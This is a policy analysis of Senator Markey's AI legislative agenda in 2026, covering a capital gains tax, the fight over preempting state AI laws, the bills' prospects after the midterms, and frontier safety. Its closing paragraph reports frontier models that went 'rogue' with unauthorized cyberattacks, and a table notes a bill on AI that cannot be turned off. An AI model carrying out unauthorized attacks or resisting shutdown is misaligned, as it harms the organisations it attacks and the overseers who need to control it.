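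But these estimates come from a system in which investors can avoid the tax completely by holding their assets until they die. In 2021 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, analyzed a 39.6 percent rate on gains for people with incomes above $1 million. It estimated that the government would lose $33 billion over ten years with stepped-up basis in place, but gain $113 billion without it.

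The rule on death is therefore the most important part of the bill. If Congress passed the higher rates but dropped that rule to win votes from farm states, the bill could lose money. Even under the full bill, a 40-year-old founder would have some reason to delay selling shares, since a later Congress might repeal it.

Tax revenue from capital gains also depends heavily on the stock market. If AI shares keep falling, both the windfalls and the money from taxing them will shrink.

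### Do investors really pay less than workers?

The summary from Markey's office says that wealthy investors pay at most 20 percent, the same marginal rate as a nurse who earns around $60,000. This comparison is unfair to the investors. After the standard deduction, a single nurse with that salary is in the 12 percent income tax bracket and reaches 20 percent only with payroll tax. A comparison that includes her payroll tax should also include the investors' surtax.

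A more serious objection is that companies pay tax on their profits before shareholders get anything. Out of $100 of profit, a company might pay $21 in federal tax and distribute $79 as a dividend, on which a rich shareholder now pays about $19. The total of $40 is close to the tax on $100 of salary at the top rate. The bill would raise that total to $53, so the name "Equal Tax Act" is debatable.

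Supporters can reasonably reply that many companies use deductions and credits to pay much less than 21 percent, and that a founder can become a billionaire before her company has earned any taxable profit. But buyers account for future corporate tax when they value a share, which weakens the second point. The case against stepped-up basis is much stronger, because that rule lets people avoid income tax on a gain entirely instead of paying it at a lower rate.

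Morris Pearl, who chairs Patriotic Millionaires, argues that investors like him should not pay a lower tax on their investment income than others pay on the money they make "through their sweat". The corporate tax is only a partial answer to this moral argument.

### A tax on all investment income

The Equal Tax Act would treat gains on AI companies the same as gains on oil companies, office buildings and paintings. It did not begin as a response to AI. Representative Delia Ramirez introduced the House version in September 2025, and none of the supporters Markey's office quoted in March 2026 mentioned AI.

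For a tax, this breadth is mostly an advantage. A tax on AI wealth alone would have to define that wealth, and Congress would struggle to separate the part of Google's value that comes from AI from the part that comes from search advertising. Shares in an electricity company might also rise because of data centers. Investors would spend heavily on lawyers to show that their gains came from something else. It would also be hard to explain why someone who got rich from AI should pay more than someone who got equally rich from casinos.

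A narrower tax might also raise little at first. In 2025 Amodei suggested that AI companies could pay the government perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from their models. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together had $27 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a 3 percent tax would raise about $3.2 billion a year. Markey's office expects the Equal Tax Act to raise about ten times as much. But AI revenue is growing fast, and a company couldn't put off a tax on revenue by holding on to its shares.

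The bill is weaker as a way of "Sharing the AI Wealth", the agenda's title for this chapter, because it would direct none of the revenue to the workers and families the chapter describes. Later Congresses would decide how to spend the money. Markey could have set some of it aside for retraining or unemployment benefits, which would also have partly filled the gap his workplace bills leave on job losses.

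## Would the bills leave states free to make their own AI laws?

The bills would largely leave states free to make their own AI laws. Markey's data center, chatbot, children's privacy and warehouse measures would all let states make stricter rules. Other federal proposals are a greater threat to state AI laws. Since 2025, President Trump and his allies in Congress have repeatedly tried to override those laws, but so far they have not passed a bill.

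### Two failed attempts in 2025

In spring 2025 the House put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into its budget bill. The ban conflicted with Senate rules against unrelated provisions in such bills, according to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*. Ted Cruz therefore rewrote it so that a state could draw on a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if it gave up regulating AI for ten years, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025). Cruz's own state, Texas, might have lost its share because its governor had just signed a broad AI law.

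The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1, but the margin overstates senators' support for state AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, who led the amendment with Markey and Maria Cantwell, mainly wanted Congress to pass federal protections for children and privacy before it blocked the states' own. In March 2026 she released a draft that would override conflicting state AI laws, and Cantwell also supports a uniform federal standard, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

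In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding a similar provision to the annual defense bill, and Trump publicly backed the idea a day after the news came out (Alvarez, 2025). By 2 December, the leaders had apparently given up. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

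### Trump's executive order

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", as Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, reports. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump told federal agencies to put pressure on the states instead:

- The attorney general would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome".
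- The Commerce Department would list the state laws it considered a problem.
- States with such laws could lose money from a federal broadband program and other grants.
- The FTC would explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make companies alter an AI model's truthful output.
- The FCC would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

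The White House said it wouldn't target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### What has the order done in practice?

In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. This was the first time the department had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection both by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

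The AI Civil Rights Act has both features. If the courts accepted this argument, Markey's bill would be vulnerable too, because equal protection binds the federal government as well as the states. But no court has ruled on it. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado jointly asked a magistrate judge to suspend deadlines in the Colorado case because state legislators might soon replace the law, and he then suspended its enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. The legislators replaced the law in May.

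**Minnesota.** In July xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" software, which turns ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude images. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). That seems at odds with the White House's promise to spare laws that protect consumers and children. On 4 September a judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI has appealed, and its free speech argument is still undecided.

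On 1 July the FTC warned in a proposed policy statement that even Colorado's replacement law may conflict with the federal ban on deception. The FTC worries that a developer might mislead users by secretly altering a model's output to avoid liability for discrimination. EPIC (2026) replied that obeying a consumer protection law isn't deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to override state laws. EPIC has the better argument, at least on deception, because a developer could comply with Colorado's law and tell users what it had changed.

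In June ABC News published an Associated Press report that the White House had given no sign of challenging a state AI law in court or withholding money. The claim about court action overlooks the Colorado case, though the Justice Department joined a company's lawsuit there rather than filing its own. The administration has also pressured Republicans in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

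The order doesn't seem to have discouraged legislators much. They introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and some of the sponsors were Republicans.

### The attempts in 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to override state AI laws "that impose undue burdens". The framework also covers child safety, copyright and companies' liability, and the administration wanted Congress to enact it by the end of the year, according to Proskauer. Markey called the proposal "offensive" and a repayment of campaign donations from technology companies (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

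In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a narrower House draft. It would have blocked state laws on developing AI models for three years, but not state laws on using AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Most of the state laws that resemble Markey's bills concern use, so the draft would not have blocked them.

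The two representatives turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill after the sponsors narrowed the section on state laws, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considered the bill an improvement but still wanted critical changes.

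In September, Senate Republican leader John Thune, Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models and override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. They had published no text, so states couldn't tell which of their laws were at risk. Cantwell had already raised concerns about the talks, Gold (2026) reports in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals by early December.

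### Markey's States' Right to Regulate AI Act

Markey answered Trump's order with a bill that is not among the agenda's eleven. In its conclusion, the agenda also argues that Congress should join the states in regulating AI instead of stopping them.

The U.S. Senate's *States' Right to Regulate AI Act* (2025) has one operative sentence, which bars the use of federal money to "implement, administer, or enforce" the order. If the bill passed, the government couldn't pay staff to run the task force, compile the list of state laws or cut grants under the order.

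The bill would do less than its name suggests:

- It would give states no new rights, and a later Congress could still override their laws.
- It wouldn't affect lawsuits by companies such as xAI.
- The Justice Department might continue to support those lawsuits by arguing that it was using its ordinary powers, not carrying out the order.

Markey introduced the bill on 17 December 2025, six days after Trump signed the order, and also filed it as an amendment to a spending package, according to his office's *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation to Block Trump's Executive Order* (2025). Filing the amendment was sensible because Congress has to pass spending bills to keep the government open and often uses them to limit what agencies may do. The bill itself went to the commerce committee, which Cruz chairs, and LegisLetter's *S. 3557* (2026) lists no later action. None of the bill's ten cosponsors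 is a Republican.

Klobuchar is one of the ten, though she later joined the talks on overriding state laws. These positions are compatible, because a senator can object to a president acting alone and still want Congress to set a national rule. Democrats Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz have a rival bill, the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal the order outright, according to *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from Murphy's office.

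### How the agenda's bills treat state laws

| Measure | Effect on state law | What a state could still do, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Data center draft, Title I | Keeps all state and local rules on building and running data centers | Reject a project that the FCC had approved |
| Data center draft, Title II | Extends federal control over connections to the grid; states must consider similar rules of their own | Decide against those rules |
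| Youth AI Privacy Act, March text | Overrides conflicting state laws but allows stricter ones | Require a reminder every 15 minutes |
| Youth AI Privacy Act, August substitute | Keeps state rules that are "at least as protective" | Bring back the 30-minute reminders |
| COPPA 2.0, Senate version | Overrides conflicting state laws but allows stronger protection | Extend the advertising ban to 17-year-olds |
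| Warehouse Worker Protection Act | Keeps stricter state laws | Set a maximum work speed |

The Equal Tax Act deals only with federal taxes and the Eliminating BIAS Act only with federal agencies, so neither would override state rules for AI companies.

It can be unclear which of two rules is stricter. Suppose a state required chatbots to look for signs of suicidal thoughts over several weeks and respond to them. The Youth AI Privacy Act's three-day limit on memory would normally prevent this. The state's rule would be better for safety but worse for privacy, so a court would have to decide whether it was "at least as protective".

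If a federal law doesn't mention state law, courts generally let a state rule stand unless a company can't obey both or the state rule obstructs what Congress intended. Many stricter workplace rules would pass that test. For example, if a state required ten days' warning before a dismissal rather than the seven in the Senate's No Robot Bosses Act, an employer could satisfy both by giving ten.

### The case for one national rule

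Legislators in all 50 states introduced AI bills in 2025, and 40 states enacted at least one, according to LexisNexis (2025). A company that sells the same product nationwide has to check each law and may have to meet several different standards.

If every state required a tenant-screening company to pay for a $10,000 audit each year, the company would spend $500,000 a year testing the same program 50 times. Markey's bills wouldn't reduce that cost, because they would add a federal minimum and leave the state requirements in place. Congress could let a company use its federal audit in any state that requires the same tests, while leaving states free to require more.

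The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents companies that would benefit from a pause on state AI laws, estimates that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion (S&P Global, 2025). That is about $60 billion a year, or nearly 1 percent of federal spending. Most of the state laws now in force are narrow or very new, so it is hard to see how they could cost that much. The estimate must depend heavily on what states might do later.

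Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a different argument when Trump signed the order, calling AI "pass/fail versus China", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. If state laws slowed the development of the best models, the whole country could lose its lead. That is a reason to worry about state rules on building models, because a developer can't easily train a different model for each state, but it is a poor reason to stop Colorado from regulating how a Denver landlord picks tenants. Most of Markey's bills deal with AI's use in areas such as work and housing, which states have long regulated.

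### What the states have shown

Supporters of state action can point out that states have passed AI laws while Congress has not, and have been quicker to correct their mistakes. Colorado is the best example for both sides. It passed a broad law in 2024, postponed it after industry complaints, and replaced it weeks before its start date of 30 June 2026. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

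| | Colorado's 2024 law | Colorado's new law | AI Civil Rights Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check by the company before it uses the system | Detailed impact assessment | None | Evaluation, with an independent auditor if harm is plausible |
| Simple scoring formulas | Probably not covered | Covered if they materially influence an important decision | Probably not covered |
| Human review after a rejection | Where technically feasible | On request | When FTC rules require it |
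| Who can sue | State attorney general | State attorney general | FTC, state attorneys general and the people affected |

Colorado fixed its AI law before anyone had to comply with it, though critics can say the first attempt left companies uncertain for two years. A national law with the same faults would have affected every state and probably been harder to change.

Markey's AI Civil Rights Act would restore much of what Colorado dropped, including evaluations for bias. Colorado's new law would still protect renters better in one respect, because it covers conventional, rules-based scores. It could therefore apply to a tool like SafeRent's, which Markey's bill might not cover. A federal law that replaced state law instead of adding to it could take that protection away.

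Among other states, Utah and Texas narrowed their AI laws or proposals, and Virginia's governor vetoed a bill as too burdensome. In 2025, California adopted detailed rules on automated decisions, including a requirement that businesses let people opt out. Connecticut stopped employers from using automated decisions as a defense against discrimination claims, but courts there can give employers credit for testing for bias in advance.

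State laws on the most advanced AI models have become more alike without action by Congress. California's transparency law took effect in January 2026, and New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to JD Supra's *The AI Enforcement Seesaw*. Illinois legislators borrowed from both and added an independent audit of whether developers follow their own safety policies. A developer could meet most of these requirements with one set of safety documents, which weakens the complaint that developers face 50 conflicting sets of rules.

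There is still little evidence on whether these laws prevent harm or what they cost. California's transparency law has been in force for less than a year, and in August Colorado's attorney general was still proposing rules to clarify the state's new law, according to Proskauer.

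## How far have the bills got, and can they pass?

None of the eleven measures has become law. The Senate has passed COPPA 2.0, and a committee has approved the Youth AI Privacy Act. The other eight bills don't appear to have moved since Markey introduced them, and the data center certificate is still a draft. All ten bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but to pass most of the agenda they will still need Republican votes in the Senate and either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

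### Where each bill stands

| Measure | Last known action | Republican cosponsors in the Senate | House companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA 2.0 | Passed the Senate on 5 March 2026; waiting in the House since 16 March | Seven | H.R. 6291; the House passed its own version in the KIDS Act on 29 June |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Approved by the commerce committee on 5 August 2026 | None known | None known |
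| Warehouse Worker Protection Act | Sent to committee on 31 July 2025 | Josh Hawley | H.R. 4896 |
| Right to Override Act | Sent to committee on 9 October 2025 | None known | None known |
| AI Civil Rights Act | Sent to committee on 2 December 2025 | None known | H.R. 6356 |
| Eliminating BIAS Act | Sent to committee on 15 January 2026 | None known | H.R. 7110 |
| Equal Tax Act | Sent to committee on 17 March 2026 | None known | H.R. 5336 |
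| AI Environmental Impacts Act | Sent to committee on 9 June 2026 | None known | H.R. 9183 |
| No Robot Bosses Act | Sent to committee on 18 June 2026 | None known | H.R. 6371 |
| Stop Spying Bosses Act | Sent to committee on 18 June 2026 | None known | H.R. 9402 |
| Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts Act | Draft published on 13 July 2026 | Not introduced | None |

COPPA 2.0 has the broadest support. The version Congress published after the committee's vote lists 21 cosponsors: 13 Democrats, seven Republicans and Angus King, an independent.

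After 3 January, Markey would have to introduce each bill again, and it would get a new number and go back to a committee. He could reuse the text and ask the same senators to sign on, but the Senate's vote on COPPA 2.0 would no longer count. The same thing happened to the version the Senate passed in 2024.

Congressional leaders could still get COPPA 2.0 into law this year by adding a compromise version to a bill that has to pass, such as one that funds the government. The Youth AI Privacy Act has the same few weeks left but is much further from becoming law, because neither chamber has voted on it.

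### Why the children's bills moved

Republicans control the committees until January, so a bill needs a Republican chair who is willing to take it up. Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, was willing to take up both children's bills. Republicans could also support COPPA 2.0 as an update of a law that companies have followed since the 1990s.

Markey called the committee's approval of his chatbot bill unanimous and a sign of bipartisan support (Senator Markey's office, *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act*, 2026). But the Senate Commerce Committee lists it as a voice vote, which doesn't record how each senator voted. Republicans had also just changed the bill, despite Democrats' objections about memory. On the same day, the committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on AI toys and Cruz's own chatbot bill, so senators of both parties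 got something they wanted.

The AI Civil Rights Act is also in Cruz's committee but hasn't had a vote. When Markey reintroduced it, Government Executive (2025) named only Democrats as supporters. The bill also relies on disparate impact, which the Trump administration has been removing from federal rules.

Hawley's cosponsorship hasn't been enough to advance the Warehouse Worker Protection Act either. The bill went to the health, education and labor committee, along with three of Markey's other bills. The committee's chair, Bill Cassidy, is Markey's Republican partner on COPPA 2.0 but does not appear to have scheduled a vote on any of the four.

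Other AI bills fit the same pattern. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one enacted law on 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz sponsored and Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes publishing sexually exploitative images of people without their consent a crime and gives websites 48 hours to remove them. The Senate has also passed a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. Congress seems most willing to act on AI when the victims are easy to identify and the rule is narrow, which is true of few of Markey's bills.

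### What the November elections changed

Markey, who is 80, won his party's nomination on 1 September by defeating Representative Seth Moulton, 47, who had campaigned for generational change (Kruesi, *Massachusetts Sen. Markey wins primary over opponent who called for generational change*, 2026). On 3 November he beat the Republican John Deaton, a lawyer and former Marine (WAMC, *Massachusetts U.S. Sen. Markey declared winner in reelection bid*, 2026). He now has six more years to pursue his bills, and on election night he promised "an epic fight" (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Markey reelected, vows 'epic fight' for his progressive agenda*, 2026).

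Counting the independents who sit with them, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Democrats to take control of the Senate in January* (2026). They won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, their largest majority since 1992, PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) reports.

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the campaign. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025. It wants a single national policy on AI instead of separate state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor stronger safeguards. Both groups backed candidates from both parties, so the Democrats' victory doesn't show that either group wasted its money.

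In his speech on 1 December, Markey called the elections a referendum on AI and data centers. He warned that voters would remain unsatisfied if their representatives came back in two years with nothing to show them, Saxena reports. But voters had many other reasons to choose Democrats. *Democratic leaders outline agenda after sweeping Congress in midterms* (Reed and Freeman, 2026) reports that the day after the election, the party's leaders named high costs, corruption and Trump's nominees as their priorities. AI is also missing from the four themes that Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate* found in both chambers: oversight, costs, health care and the war with Iran. Markey's best approach may be to appeal to the concern about costs by presenting his data center rules as a way to hold down electricity bills.

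### How many votes would the bills need?

| Step | Votes needed if every member votes | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 258 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 258 | Up to 32 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The table assumes that all Democrats vote together, but they may split on a bill that unions like and employers oppose. The 60-vote rule will probably survive, because Chuck Schumer kept his post as Democratic leader by defeating Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to change how the filibuster works (Stanton, 2026, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*).

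The Equal Tax Act could avoid that rule, because Congress can pass taxes and spending with a simple majority through a process called budget reconciliation. The data center draft's grants might qualify too, but its certificate probably wouldn't, because each provision has to be mainly about the budget. Trump could still veto the resulting bill, and a tax increase on wealthy investors would give him an obvious reason to do so.

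Democratic committee chairs should at least get more of the bills to a vote. Parties choose chairs largely by seniority, Jenner & Block note, so Maria Cantwell is likely to take over the commerce committee and Bernie Sanders the health, education and labor committee. Sheldon Whitehouse, the top Democrat on the environment committee, plans to seek the chair of the judiciary committee instead. That could leave the environment committee to another senior member, possibly Markey.

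The bills' chances in the next Congress would still differ a great deal:

- **COPPA 2.0** has the best chance. Both parties have voted for it, and the White House wants child safety in a federal AI law.
- **The Youth AI Privacy Act** could also pass, but Democrats would have to decide whether to restore parents' right to sue. Doing so might lose the Republican votes they need.
- **The data center bills** might pass in part. Greg Landsman plans one "mega" bill in the House on electricity costs, water use and secrecy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). Yearly reports would fit into it more easily than a federal certificate.
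- **The Warehouse Worker Protection Act** already has one of the four Republican senators it would need, if Hawley still supports it.
- **The other workplace bills and the AI Civil Rights Act** could pass the House, but it is hard to see four Republican senators voting for them as written.

Even popular ideas can take a long time to become law. In September 2026, senators of both parties told the Associated Press that no AI legislation was about to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*). Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

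### What do Americans think?

Markey cites four polls to argue that "Congress must regulate AI now".

| Poll | People asked | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,023 adults, June 2025 | Whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% equally both |
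| NBC News | 1,000 registered voters, early 2026 | Whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, or the reverse | 57% said the risks outweigh the benefits |
| Economist/YouGov | American adults, May 2026 | How fast AI is advancing | 71% said too fast |
| Gallup | Almost 1,600 people aged 14 to 29, early 2026 | How AI makes them feel | 18% said hopeful |

These respectable polls show that Americans are uneasy about AI, but people can worry about AI without wanting any particular law. None of the questions in the table refers to a bill, its cost or who would enforce it. The Pew figure was a year old when Markey released his agenda.

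A 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 adults is more useful because respondents had to choose between safety rules and faster development. 80 percent wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while only 9 percent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. This is good evidence that Americans want some regulation, but it doesn't show that they want Markey's version, since "rules for AI safety" could range from a privacy law to a test for dangerous models.

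Opinion on data centers was more evenly divided in 2025. In an August poll of registered voters by Heatmap, a climate news site, 44 percent supported building one near their home and 42 percent opposed it. Opposition may have grown since then, given the number of cities that have banned or paused construction. But voters who want no data center nearby might not be satisfied with a federal certificate that lets a company build one.

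### What other plans in Congress would do

Members of Congress disagree about which danger to deal with first.

| Plan | What it mainly tries to prevent | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Markey's agenda | Harm to workers, children, patients, renters and people near data centers | Separate rules for each use of AI, and a tax |
| Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium | AI growing before the public has protections | Stop building and upgrading AI data centers |
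| Sanders's superintelligence bill | AI that far exceeds human abilities | Ban it |
| Cantwell's October 2026 framework | Catastrophic risk | Proposals for Congress, not yet a law |
| John Kennedy's bill (Republican) | AI that people can't turn off | Make developers build in a shutdown mechanism |
| Hawley's bipartisan bill | Threats to national security, civil liberties and jobs | Federal evaluation of advanced AI |
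| FRONTIER Act (bipartisan) | Serious accidents and misuse of the most advanced models | Safety plans, audits and incident reports |
| Talks between John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar | Unsafe models and conflicting state laws | Let the government block a release, and override state laws |
| Warner's Workforce Transparency Act | Decisions about jobs without good information | Collect better data on AI and work |

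The moratorium is much stricter than Markey's certificate, because even a clean and quiet data center would have to wait until Congress passed laws on several other subjects. According to Steptoe, these laws would have to provide for federal approval of AI products before release, ensure that workers share in the gains, and protect communities from higher energy costs and environmental harm. Residents would also have to approve new data centers, which could not receive government subsidies.

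If Congress took five years to agree on all this, construction would stop for that long. Supporters could reply that the halt would give companies a reason to want those laws. Markey's approach is easier to defend for a site with plenty of water and power, while the moratorium would put far more pressure on the industry. The moratorium would also restrict exports of computing hardware to countries without comparable policies, so that companies couldn't avoid it just by building abroad.

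Hawley's proposal appears to be the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he introduced with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in September 2025. It would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing program before releasing them. The two senators also have a narrower bill, the GUARD Act, which would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages. Markey deliberately left that requirement out of his own chatbot bill.

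### Why is there no bill on frontier safety?

None of the agenda's bills addresses catastrophic risk or would require safety tests of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. For example, no bill would require a developer to test, before release, whether a model could help an amateur shut down a city's water supply, though the AI Civil Rights Act might require testing the same model for discrimination in hiring or lending. The FCC's review of a data center wouldn't cover what the models inside can do either.

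In 2023 Markey introduced one bill to study whether AI could help people make biological weapons and another to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control. He hasn't explained why his agenda leaves them out.

There are good reasons to concentrate on present harms. A renter or a warehouse worker can show what happened to her, and Congress can draw on decades of experience with housing and labor law. It is harder to write a test for an accident that hasn't happened, and a poor test could reassure people about a dangerous model. Markey may also see little need to repeat what Cantwell, Hawley and others are doing. Their bills wouldn't help a nurse or a delivery driver, so bills like his are needed too.

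The case for including a bill on frontier safety is stronger, though. Most of the agenda's bills would punish a company after it had broken a rule, or let people claim compensation. That works reasonably well for an unfair dismissal but badly for a disaster that kills thousands of people. Because each bill is separate, adding one on frontier safety wouldn't have delayed the others.

Having his own safety bill in the agenda could also help Markey bargain. Thune and Cruz want to combine safety rules for advanced models with limits on state laws. Markey opposes those limits, and his bill would let him offer senators safety rules without them. Even the industry has been asking for rules. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for AI companies to slow down, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him.

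Frontier risk also increasingly meets Markey's own test, which is that the harm is already happening. In December 2026 an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast described frontier models that had "gone rogue with unauthorized cyberattacks". A company hacked by an AI system has already been harmed, just as a tenant rejected by an algorithm has.
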